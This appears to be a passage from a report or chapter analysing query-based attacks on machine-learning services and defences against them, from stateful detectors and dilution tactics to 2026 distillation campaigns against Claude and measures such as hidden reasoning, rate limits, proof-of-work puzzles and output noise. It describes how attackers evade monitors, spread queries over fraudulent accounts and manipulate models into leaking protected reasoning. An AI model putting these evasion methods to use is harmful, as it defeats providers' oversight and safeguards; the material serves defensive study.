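Eykholt and colleagues measured how quickly such detectors notice an attack. They trained two copies of a standard network on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with adversarial training. They attacked each copy with projected gradient descent, which needs white-box access, and with Square Attack, which needs only scores. They ran 100 trials for each combination of network and attack, starting each trial from a random test image that the network had classified correctly.

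Without monitoring, every attack eventually succeeded. On the ordinary network, the white-box attack took 6.7 queries on average and Square Attack took 63. On the adversarially trained network, they took 21 and 72. The attacks ran in rounds of several queries, and the white-box attack used three per round.

The researchers then added three detectors, one at a time, each of which stored the last 50 images. One raised an alarm if every pixel value in a new image was less than 8 away, on a scale of 0 to 255, from the matching value in a stored image. The other two were Blacklight and a simpler similarity hash. An attacker now had to fool the network before an alarm went off. The table shows how many of 100 attacks each detector caught.

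| Detector | White-box attack, ordinary network | White-box attack, adversarially trained network | Square Attack, ordinary network | Square Attack, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel difference | 65 | 94 | 66 | 76 |
| Simpler similarity hash | 51 | 87 | 83 | 92 |
| Blacklight | 59 | 93 | 76 | 87 |

The independent model greatly underestimates how often the pixel-difference detector catches attackers. If each query were flagged independently with probability p = 0.001, a six-query attack would escape 99.4% of the time. In the experiment, 35% of white-box attackers escaped on the ordinary network and 6% on the adversarially trained one. Those who escaped all won in the first round, when the detector had nothing to compare. The detector caught the rest in the second round, after six queries.

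Adversarial training therefore made the monitoring more effective. It rarely stopped the attacks in this simulation, but fewer succeeded on the first try, and monitoring can detect an attacker who has to try again. Square Attack lasted a little longer because its queries vary more. The detectors caught it after 17 to 34 queries on average.

The query counts may be too low for a realistic attack on a defended model. In a separate test, with a stated limit of 8 on the change to each pixel value, the adversarially trained network still classified 51.6% of images correctly under the white-box attack and 81.3% under Square Attack. In the simulation, however, both attacks succeeded in all 100 trials. The simulated attackers must have had more freedom to alter the images than those in the accuracy test, perhaps because the alteration could grow from one round to the next.

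The white-box results also involve an unlikely attacker, who sends every intermediate image to the monitored service and needs it to return gradients. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledge that a public interface is very unlikely to provide them. Someone who had stolen the weights would send only the finished image, so these detectors would have no earlier attempt to compare it with. Only the Square Attack columns apply to an outsider who depends on queries, and in those the detectors caught between 66 and 92 attacks out of 100.

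### False alarms and harmless traffic

If a service keeps a separate record for each user, an attacker can evade detection by opening many accounts and sending one query from each. To catch this, the service has to compare every query with those of all users, which could cause false alarms when two strangers send similar material. Eykholt and colleagues tested Blacklight on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 recordings of short voice commands. It raised no false alarms, even though many of the landmark photographs show the same places.

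The absence of alarms among 117,577 photographs is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 in 39,000. Test sets also contain few of the near-copies that real customers produce when they resend a failed request, crop a picture and try again, or submit successive frames of a video.

An attacker who suspects monitoring can also dilute the attack with harmless queries, so that most of the images on record are unrelated to it. Eykholt and colleagues tried this against Blacklight on the adversarially trained network, sending batches of random test images between attack rounds and ignoring the answers.

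| Harmless rounds between attack rounds | White-box attacker wins | Mean rounds to win | Square Attack wins | Mean rounds to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1.3 | 13 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 14 | 8.6 | 16 | 27.5 |
| 15 | 20 | 19.2 | 19 | 59.1 |
| 35 | 25 | 39.6 | 23 | 109.7 |

Diluting attacks with harmless rounds made successful ones about 30 times longer, and the detector still caught most attackers. With 35 harmless rounds, the detector won 75 of the 100 white-box trials. For Square Attack, the paper reports 67 wins for the detector and 23 for the attacker, which leaves ten trials unexplained. Even if the attacker won all ten, its success rate would be 33%.

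The paper's text nevertheless reports a success rate of almost 100% when the attacker uses more than 35 harmless rounds. The table has no such row, so the claim may come from unpublished runs. It is plausible for 50 rounds or more, because the detector stores only 50 images and would no longer have the previous attack image. After 35 rounds, the detector would still have that image.

The white-box figures are also hard to interpret. At the widest spacing, the attackers who won had sent only 3.3 attack queries on average, little more than one round, so most had probably succeeded before the detector had two attack images to compare. The simulation also counts a false alarm on a harmless image as a win for the attacker, which may explain part of the rise from 7 wins to 25.

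Dilution costs more when the detector has a longer memory. If the service stores the last W images, the attacker needs about W harmless ones between attack rounds. Square Attack took about 15 rounds on the adversarially trained network, so a memory of 50 images would require some 700 harmless ones. At 50 cents per 1,000 queries, the whole attack would cost about 40 cents. With a memory of one million images, a single adversarial example would take about 14 million queries and cost $7,000. The attacker also has to guess W. Guessing too high wastes time and money, while guessing too low leads to detection, after which the service can make its detector more sensitive or limit the user's query rate.

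Besides adding harmless traffic, attackers can design their attacks around the detector, and Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that such attacks could defeat the early stateful detectors.

### When a blocked query costs more than an answered one

The cost formula charges the same price, c, for every query, but in many security systems the answer affects what the query costs. An image that passes a content filter attracts no attention. One that the filter blocks may lead to a warning, a slower service or a review by a human moderator. Debenedetti and colleagues drew attention to this difference in 2023. If Q₀ queries get through and Q₁ trigger the defence, a better formula is

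cost ≈ c₀Q₀ + c₁Q₁

where c₁ may be hundreds of times larger than c₀. The best attack is then no longer the one with the fewest queries.

Suppose an attacker wants to find where the line between a permitted image and a blocked one crosses the border between the two classes, to the nearest thousandth of the line's length. Repeated halving takes ten queries, of which about five are blocked. Moving from the permitted image in steps of a thousandth takes about 500 queries on average, but only the last is blocked. An attacker who accepts two blocked queries can take long steps until one is blocked, then search the last gap in short steps, which takes at most 45 queries in total. If an ordinary query costs 1 cent and a blocked one costs $10, halving costs about $50, the small-step search about $15, and the two-stage search at most $20.43.

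The single-step search saves money here but sends many very similar images, which stateful detection is designed to flag. An attacker facing both defences has to balance them, since reducing exposure to one may increase exposure to the other.

Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several existing attacks to trigger the defence less often. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the new versions still sent a few hundred queries that the target classified as bad, and they consider that plenty to alert a defender. This judgement is reasonable for a service that counts such queries by account or by similarity. On a large platform that blocks millions of items a day, a few hundred bad queries spread over many accounts might be hard to find.

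Some systems give attackers no direct answer. Eykholt and colleagues discuss an attack by Xu and colleagues on a program that looks for improper access to hospital records. A staff member opens a record without permission and hides this by opening others, chosen so that the program detects nothing unusual. To test whether a pattern of access would pass, the attacker would have to open real records, leave entries in the log, and infer from the lack of consequences that the program had not flagged the pattern.

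Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the attacker the detection model and a large part of the access log. With the whole log, the attack hid 77% of the target accesses and all of the covering accesses. With partial knowledge, those rates fell to 70% and 25%. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that even for this partial knowledge, the attacker would need to know of nearly 25,000 accesses a week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. Collecting the rest would probably involve more suspicious activity than the original offence.

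### When nobody is watching

Probing exposes an attacker only if somebody looks at the queries. In three of the four cases that Eykholt and colleagues reviewed from MITRE's catalogue, the attacker could query the model as often as they liked. Researchers at Silent Break Security found that Proofpoint, an email security company, was adding its spam model's scores to the headers of the messages it scanned. They sent many emails, trained a substitute model on the scores, and used it to design messages that evaded the filter.

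In another case, testers at the security company Kaspersky sent descriptions of harmless and malicious files to the company's own malware detector and trained a substitute model on its yes-or-no answers. In the third case, in 2018, two fraudsters in China used a modified phone to bypass the camera and feed synthetic faces into a face-recognition app, and issued fake tax invoices through a shell company. The app appears to have allowed unlimited attempts.

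Eykholt and colleagues found no discussion of monitoring or logging in any of these three accounts. The formula's p may have been close to zero, so even thousands of queries would have carried little risk. Simple limits on repeated attempts, which are common for passwords, would have made at least the face-recognition attack harder.

### Distillation campaigns against Claude

The largest publicly reported cases of unauthorised querying are distillation campaigns. Their operators wanted to copy capabilities rather than prepare adversarial examples, but they also had to send many queries without losing access. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4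 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation, this time against Alibaba. It told US lawmakers that nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts had conducted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report relayed by Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba*. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* puts the number of accounts at more than 25,000.

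Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) revised the scale upwards. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. This period overlaps with the one covered by the June accusation, so the two totals cannot be added. The table compares these figures with those for two other companies. Its averages are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

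| Accused company and period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February 2026 | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | not known |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| Alibaba, peak day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 860 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
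| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 13 |

Most of these averages are low. A programmer who uses a chatbot all day could easily exceed 26 exchanges, so a limit on each account's volume would have missed much of the traffic or blocked many honest customers. Some accounts may have been far busier than others, however. On Alibaba's peak day, the average account had an exchange about every 100 seconds around the clock, which would be much easier to notice.

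The account formula gives a rough estimate of the risk each query carried. If the Alibaba accounts in the June accusation had all stayed in use until Anthropic closed them, p / k would be 25,000 divided by 28.8 million, or about one closure for every 1,150 exchanges. The true rate during the campaign was probably lower, because some accounts may have survived until Anthropic shut down the whole network. Even at $10 per account, replacing closed accounts at this rate would add less than one cent per exchange. The operators may not have paid full price, because Anthropic reports that the services supplying such accounts often use stolen payment cards and access keys, which shifts part of the cost to other people.

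These figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping the copying and has used the campaigns to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. They cover only the campaigns it found. The increase in the Alibaba total from 28.8 million to 151 million may reflect the longer period, faster querying after June, or traffic that Anthropic missed at first. In the February case against MiniMax, Anthropic noticed the campaign while it was still running, but MiniMax collected more than 13 million answers in total.

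Lawfare mentions a smaller attack, on Google's Gemini, that involved 100,000 queries, less than 1% of the number in the June accusation against Alibaba. That is still about a hundred times the roughly 1,000 queries that Kaneko and Baldwin's text-only attacker needed to get past a model's safeguards. That attacker needed no more queries than the average Alibaba account allegedly sent. The campaigns are therefore weak evidence of how often a provider would notice someone probing for one jailbreak.

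### How Anthropic recognised the campaigns

Individual prompts often looked innocent. One type asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-supported insights, which many legitimate customers might also want. But Anthropic received variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill. A stateful detector looks for similar resemblances between images, but here the provider can find them only by comparing different accounts.

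Besides having prompts in common, the accounts linked to DeepSeek used the same payment methods and sent requests with identical patterns and coordinated timing. Anthropic interprets this as an attempt to spread the load, partly to avoid detection, but the coordination helped connect the accounts. Anthropic also compared IP addresses and other technical details, and in some cases other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors.

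Querying also revealed who the attackers were and what they were working on. Anthropic used request metadata to trace some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It matched other accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It confirmed the timing of MiniMax's campaign by comparing it with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, which few ordinary customers would do.

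Anthropic's September report describes reconnaissance by a company that it does not name in this passage. The company sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. If each request independently had a 0.001 probability of being flagged, at least one of the 12,000 would almost certainly have been flagged. Detection would not necessarily have prevented the attack, because the company needed only a few successful techniques and could reuse them from other accounts.

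Banning accounts one at a time is also ineffective when the attacker has replacements ready. Alibaba had nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all of them together. It also uses classifiers trained to recognise extraction, can require suspicious customers to verify their identity, and takes separate measures to make copied answers less useful.

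### Hiding among real customers

Proxy services, which resell access to models, offer a better form of dilution than the IBM and Stony Brook experiment used. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A proxy service earns money from the harmless queries, which the attacker in the experiment had to pay for, so adding more of them can make its hidden traffic safer and more profitable.

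Some companies went further and used real people's questions for distillation. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as its Kimi model's own, and saved at least some of them for training. Over ten days it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Real customers' requests vary as much as normal traffic, so comparing their wording would reveal little, although the network of accounts could still look suspicious.

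A company that hides its probing among its customers' requests may reveal more about the customers than about itself. The requests forwarded to Anthropic contained customers' names, passwords for live systems and internal company documents. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company had entered internal code and working credentials, apparently believing that only Kimi would process them.

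An attacker who buys a model's answers doesn't have to query it. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from applications and routing services that recorded their users' conversations. Anthropic might notice the reseller's accounts, but it would see only ordinary use by many people. For the buyer, Q and the risk of losing an account are both zero.

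### The official warning and the replies

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint warning about these campaigns. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the international brand of the Chinese company Zhipu. According to MeriTalk's summary, the campaigns allegedly extracted billions of tokens through millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

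In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies claim that such campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the copying took place. The number of queries alone cannot establish it, because a company could collect millions of answers and still make most of its progress through its own research. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the companies spread their requests over the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, resellers and proxy services. Each provider would then see only part of the activity, so it would be useful for them to share what they find.

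Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when Internazionale published *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) two days after the warning. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had also not replied to the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* about the June accusation. The Chinese embassy in Washington had rejected earlier US accusations of the same kind. According to PC Gamer, it called a White House memo on the subject "pure slander", and TechRadar quotes its statement that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights."

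Tian Feng, the expert whom Chen and Zhang interviewed, called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic and the US agencies agree that the technique is legitimate in itself. They object to false accounts, evasion of access controls and copying without permission, which Tian's point does not answer. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused in September of buying transcripts.

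## Defences that make information costly to gather

Closing accounts and checking identities make probing more expensive, but they also inconvenience honest customers. Nearly every defence that restricts information has this side effect, so it helps to compare the two costs:

cost ratio = extra cost to the attacker / extra cost to an honest user

Suppose a service raises its price by a tenth of a cent per query. An attack of 10,000 queries then costs $10 more, which is 100 times the extra 10 cents that a customer sending 100 queries pays. A business that sends 100,000 queries pays $100 more, which is ten times the attacker's increase. The defence can therefore suit a service whose customers send few queries but not one whose customers send many.

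An extra $10 won't deter a fraudster who expects to make thousands. Honest users usually far outnumber attackers, so even a small burden on each user adds up. A ten-minute identity check takes 100,000 customers about 16,700 hours in total.

### Giving out less information

Customers of a hosted model lose very little when its weights are kept secret, because they only need the answers. Outside researchers lose more, since they cannot examine or adapt the model. The effect on attackers varies widely. In transfer tests by Wang and colleagues, attacking without the weights reduced the success rate by between almost nothing and 92 percentage points.

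Zhang and colleagues recommend also protecting the training data and the details of how the developer built the system, so that outsiders find it harder to train a good substitute. This also has a drawback, because customers use such details to decide whether a model suits their work. Papernot and colleagues could work out the type of Amazon's model from the company's documentation, which was also useful to honest customers.

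Returning labels instead of scores slows many attacks. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries to copy a model without its confidence values. Some honest users need scores, such as a hospital that sorts scans by urgency, but an app that names plants needs only the label. A provider could offer scores only to customers who ask for them and pass a check. However, an attacker who prepares an input on a substitute model and sends only the finished version doesn't need scores.

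Some systems have no reason to give outsiders feedback and can withhold it with almost no downside. Proofpoint could have left its spam scores out of message headers with almost no effect on most recipients, who only need the filter to sort their mail. An attacker could still open a mailbox behind the filter and see which test messages arrived, but this gives label-only feedback, without the scores. If the filter also discards spam without notifying the sender, attackers without such a mailbox learn nothing, but honest senders also don't find out when their messages are blocked by mistake.

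### Hiding a language model's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, known as the model's reasoning or chain of thought, is valuable to anyone training a copy of the model because it can contain the method as well as the result. Some providers hide it or show only a summary. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Interconnects, says fear of distillation is probably why Google's Gemini quickly switched from showing its reasoning to hiding it.

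In *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), OpenAI reported a test of how much seeing a model's exact reasoning helps someone copy it. It trained copies from the same starting model, some on what an ordinary user can see (final answers, summaries of the reasoning and tool use) and others on the exact reasoning. Those trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, the advantage persisted after further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, when the copies could use more computing per task. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes a copy worse, but a copier can still train on the answers, summaries and tool use.

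A model's reasoning can also leak. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI describes a group that had been extracting it since early July 2026. The operators obtained the protected text by manipulating their interactions with the models, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. This is hard to rule out, because a model uses its reasoning to write the answer, and a cleverly worded request may lead it to copy the reasoning into the answer.

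This secrecy harms some honest users more than others. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe loses almost nothing. In a critical blog post, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) argues that developers of autonomous agents lose much more, because they pay for the hidden text and need it to follow what an agent is doing. O'Shei concedes that the text isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. Without it, a faulty process may run longer before anybody stops it. Researchers lose something too, since some prominent early work on reasoning built on Gemini, according to Interconnects.

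### Rate limits and identity checks

A rate limit caps the number of queries an account may send in a given time. Bhagoji and colleagues' ten-step finite-difference attack takes 61,440 queries per image. At a limit of 1,000 queries a day, one image would take one account 62 days, or 62 accounts one day. But their attack on Clarifai's content filter took about 200 queries per image, so one account could attack about five images a day within the limit. A limit low enough to prevent this would also block many honest customers.

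Attackers can get around a rate limit by opening more accounts, so its effectiveness depends on how hard new accounts are to get. If each account costs $5, an attacker who needs 62 of them spends $310. If an identity check raises the cost to $50 per account, the total rises by $2,790 to $3,100. An honest customer goes through the check once. If that takes $5 worth of time, the check adds about 560 times as much to the attacker's costs as to the customer's.

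This advantage shrinks if attackers can buy accounts that have already passed the check, or send their queries through a proxy service. In the distillation campaigns against Claude, many accounts sent so few queries a day that an ordinary query limit would hardly have affected them. Identity checks can burden some honest people far more than a ten-minute delay would. Anyone without the accepted documents loses access altogether, and everyone else gives up some privacy.

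### Making users work for their answers

A service could also require more computing time from users whose queries reveal more about the model. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a user's computer solve a puzzle before the user sees an answer. The puzzle becomes harder as that user's queries reveal more, and its solution is called a proof of work.

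The puzzle comes from HashCash, a system designed to protect servers from floods of requests. The service sends a string of text, and the user's computer searches for an ending that makes the hash of the whole string begin with k zero bits. Hashes look random, so the computer has to try one ending after another, and each additional zero doubles the expected number of attempts:

expected attempts = 2^k

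Ten zeros take about 1,000 attempts and twenty take about a million. The service can check a solution by computing a single hash.

To set the puzzle's difficulty, Dziedzic and colleagues estimate how much each query reveals about the training data. They train up to 250 additional models on that data and let them vote on the answer. The more the models disagree, the more the query is estimated to reveal. The service adds up these estimates for each user and compares the total with what an honest user would have reached after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference.

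The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10. To represent an honest user, they sent randomly chosen images of the kind the model was built to classify. The last column gives the accuracy of a copy trained on the model's answers.

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
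| Attacker with suitable images (MixMatch) | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
| Attacker who extends a few suitable images (Jacobian) | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 200 seconds | 30.5% |
| Attacker with images from another collection (Knockoff) | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 23,921 seconds | 64.0% |
| The same, with more queries | 30,000 | 494 seconds | 86,185 seconds | 87.8% |
| Attacker with only artificial images (DataFree) | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

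The puzzles increased the honest user's time by 23% on one dataset, and by 14% and 3% on two others. The attacker who sent 9,000 images from another collection took 161 times as long with the puzzles as without them. They added about 23,800 seconds for this attacker and 34 for the honest user, or about 700 times as much.

The defence hardly affected the attacker with suitable images. This attacker's time rose by about the same proportion as the honest user's (a cost ratio of 0.9), and the attack produced the most accurate copy in the table. It used MixMatch, a training method that makes good use of a small number of answers by also learning from unlabelled images. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that an attacker may not be able to collect suitable images. That may be true of medical scans, but photographs of everyday objects are easy to find.

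The Jacobian attack matters most for adversarial examples, because Papernot and colleagues used it to train substitute models. With the puzzles, it took 1.3 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 times as long on MNIST, but 7.7 times as long on a collection of photographed house numbers. Dziedzic and colleagues note that the attack produces inaccurate copies, but its MNIST copy was 81.4% accurate, about as accurate as the substitute that Papernot and colleagues used to fool MetaMind's classifier on 84.24% of images. A comparable proof of work would therefore have done little to stop that attack.

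Even where the puzzles slow attackers greatly, they cost them little money. At 5 cents an hour for a rented processor core, 23,921 seconds of computing costs about 33 cents. If the service made every puzzle 100 times harder, the attack would cost about $33, while the honest user would wait almost an hour longer for 9,000 answers. Someone with a slow computer would wait even longer. The service also has to run its additional models on every query.

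Dziedzic and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. One attacker chose queries on which the voting models were likely to agree, which reduced the charge but in most cases also made the copy less accurate. The researchers did not test an attacker with many accounts. Because the charge builds up separately for each user, splitting the queries among 100 accounts would leave each with only a hundredth of the excess, and the exponential increase would barely begin. They suggest setting the charge for each query separately to prevent this, but leave the idea for later work.

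### Adding noise to the scores

A service can add random noise to its scores to conceal small differences between them. Suppose the noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ, which measures its typical size. The attacker wants to know which of two inputs has the higher score, and the true scores differ by δ. If σ is much larger than δ, one answer for each input reveals almost nothing. But the attacker can send each input n times and compare the averages. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error that remains, is

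σ · √(2 / n)

For a fairly reliable comparison, the attacker needs this to be no more than half the gap, δ/2. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n = 8σ² / δ²

If two inputs' scores differ by 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the number of queries per input, n, is 8 × 0.1² / 0.01², or 800. The attacker therefore makes 1,600 queries to compare the two inputs, instead of the 2 needed without noise. If the noise is roughly bell-shaped, averaging the results gives the right order about 98% of the time.

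Without noise, estimating the whole gradient for a small colour photograph by finite differences takes 6,144 queries. If noise raised that number 800 times, the estimate would take 4.9 million queries. At 50 cents per 1,000 queries, the price of one step of the attack would rise from about $3 to nearly $2,500.

An attacker can often manage with less precision. With 50 queries per input instead of 800, the comparison is still right 69% of the time. If all the slopes are the same size, moving every pixel in the direction that seems best produces about 38% of the full increase in loss. The attacker can also test larger changes to the input, since doubling the difference in scores cuts the number of queries needed to a quarter.

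Averaging doesn't help if the noise is always the same for the same input. A service can arrange this by calculating the noise from the input and a secret key. The attacker can try averaging over many slightly different inputs, but stateful detection checks for this kind of similarity. Averaging also can't undo rounding when the score is otherwise fixed, or remove a consistent bias, because it only reduces errors that cancel out.

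Honest users get the same noisy scores as attackers. If a model gives an input a score of 0.6 and the customer's threshold is 0.5, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 puts the score on the wrong side 16% of the time. The service can avoid this by choosing the label before it adds the noise. Dziedzic and colleagues describe a defence by Lee and colleagues (2019) that distorts the probabilities but leaves the most likely class unchanged. The distortion doesn't affect customers who only use the label, but returning labels alone would protect them just as well. Customers who need to detect small differences between scores also have to average repeated queries, and they need as many per comparison as the attacker does.

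### Replacing the model

An attacker's knowledge of a model may lose its value when the developer replaces the model. Suppose an attack costs $5,000 to prepare and the attacker uses it ten times a day. If the model stays in service for a year, preparation costs $1.37 per use. If the developer replaces the model every week and the attacker has to start again each time, preparation costs $71 per use. Frequent replacement also makes work for honest customers, who may have to test their own products with each new model.

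Replacing a model only helps if attacks built on the old model fail on the new one. If a developer retrains the same architecture on the same data, anyone who stole the old weights has a close substitute for the new model. In RAND's experiment, an attacker who knew the data and architecture reduced the target's accuracy to 10%, almost as low as the 8% an attacker with the weights achieved.

Zhang and colleagues tested a way to make the replacement model differ more from the original. The developer divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, deploys one and keeps the others in reserve. If there is credible evidence that someone has stolen the deployed model's weights, the developer replaces it with one from the reserve.

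The drawback of dividing the training data is that each model learns from less of it. Zhang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among three models, which were 10% to 12% accurate under a black-box attack. A single model trained on all the data was 18% accurate, so the defender loses 6 to 8 points whether or not anybody steals the weights.

Whether shelving models is worthwhile depends on how likely the weights are to be stolen. If that probability is p, the full model's expected accuracy under attack is 8p + 18(1 − p) percent. With shelved models it is about 11%, if the developer notices every theft immediately and switches models. The two are equal when p is 0.7, so shelving helps only if theft is more than 70% likely. If a stronger white-box attack reduced the full model's accuracy to zero, the threshold would be about 40%. Zhang and colleagues likewise consider shelving advisable only when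 a white-box attack is very likely.

In their other results, the target kept 16% accuracy when the attacker had the training data but guessed the architecture wrongly. This suggests, though they did not test it, that a developer whose weights had leaked might do better to train a different architecture on all the data than to divide the data in advance.

Retraining can also remove a weakness after the defender discovers it. In another test, Zhang and colleagues used a model that finds and identifies vehicles in radar images. They simulated small metal reflectors on the vehicles, which lowered the model's score on a standard accuracy measure from 57% to 32%. After they retrained the model on images with reflectors, the score rose to 56%. However, the reflectors were always at the centre of the vehicle, and an attacker could try other positions or larger reflectors.

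A developer can also change the input before it reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of each image in a way that an attacker would find hard to reproduce. This made attacks much less effective, however much the attacker knew about the model. But it also cut accuracy on ordinary images by 20%, from 73% to 53% if they mean percentage points, or to about 58% if they mean a fifth of the original. Shuffling breaks up the local patterns that convolutional networks rely on. Honest users bear this loss even when nobody is attacking. An attacker who learned the order of the shuffle could include it in the gradient calculation, and the defence would lose most of its value.

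Distillers may even welcome a replacement because, like MiniMax, they usually want the newest model's abilities.

### Altering the answers that suspects receive

If a service closes a suspicious account, the owner learns that the service has noticed something. If it changes its answers instead, it can waste an attacker's time and money, because a copy trained on wrong answers learns the wrong behaviour. Dziedzic and colleagues describe two such defences. Orekondy and colleagues alter the probabilities the model returns to misdirect the copy's training, which requires gradient calculations that take a lot of computation. Kariyappa and Qureshi give wrong answers to inputs that look unlike those the model normally handles.

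Defences that look for unusual inputs have the same weakness as the puzzles, because an attacker with suitable images looks like an honest user. PRADA, a detector that Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, relies on attackers mixing natural images with artificial ones. Dziedzic and colleagues report that it does not work against later attacks that use only natural images. An attacker who suspects false answers can also send the same input from a second account and compare the two answers.

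A wrong answer puts honest customers at greater risk than a refusal does, because they may act on it without knowing that anything is wrong. If a service blocks their request, they can complain or use another service.

Developers can also hide a watermark in a model, a pattern that lets them recognise a copy later. This may help in a dispute with a competitor who sells the copy. But it can't stop an attacker who keeps the copy private and uses it to prepare adversarial examples.

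### Anthropic's measures against distillation

In October 2026, Anthropic described a combination of restrictions, monitoring and penalties in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the technical measures mainly protect Claude's reasoning, which distillers value more than its final answers.

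The first set of measures limits where the reasoning can go. A program that continues a conversation usually sends the earlier messages back to the provider, sometimes with a protected record of the reasoning. An attacker may be able to rewrite those messages and then get the model to reveal the reasoning in its new context. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes three restrictions:

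- New accounts opened since 31 August to use Claude through its programming interface can't change certain parts of the earlier conversation when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5.
- Older models with weaker protection can't read reasoning produced by recent ones.
- With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the resulting reasoning, so a distiller can't generate it through one organisation's account and extract it through another's.

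Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to block direct or disguised requests for the reasoning. Teams inside and outside the company tried to get past it, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic considers the system about as robust as its safeguards against bioweapons, and puts the false-positive rate below 0.1%.

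Anthropic still looks for links between accounts that keep trying and has banned tens of thousands of them, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign began. It also caps usage.

Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers. The company that Anthropic says tried more than 12,000 ways of extracting reasoning would now pay for many of its failures. If the filters block 90% of extraction attempts and 0.1% of honest requests, an attacker pays for 900 times as many blocked requests as an honest customer who sends the same total. This is a better ratio of attacker burden to honest-user burden than the puzzles of Dziedzic and colleagues achieved on CIFAR-10. Disguising the queries as ordinary traffic also helps less, because the attacker still has to ask for the reasoning. But an honest customer who sends 10,000 requests could pay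 for up to ten that the filters blocked by mistake.

Some customers had to adapt their software to the new restrictions. Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, a cost that the ratio does not include.

Early evidence from Anthropic, quoted in The Straits Times, suggests that these measures together made the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract "10 to 100 times lower", a reduction of about 90% to 99%. If the yield from each account fell by the same proportion, a distiller would need 10 to 100 times as many accounts to collect the same amount of reasoning.

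There are good reasons to treat this result cautiously. KultureGeek points out that the measurements are Anthropic's own, not an independent audit. The range is wide, and the restrictions on new accounts were only six weeks old when Anthropic published it. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so if some distillers became better at hiding, the true reduction is smaller. The figure covers only reasoning, and distillers can still collect the final answers.

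Earlier countermeasures had not ended distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic described its efforts to prevent it, but in June the company accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" (quoted in Lawfare).

### OpenAI's results

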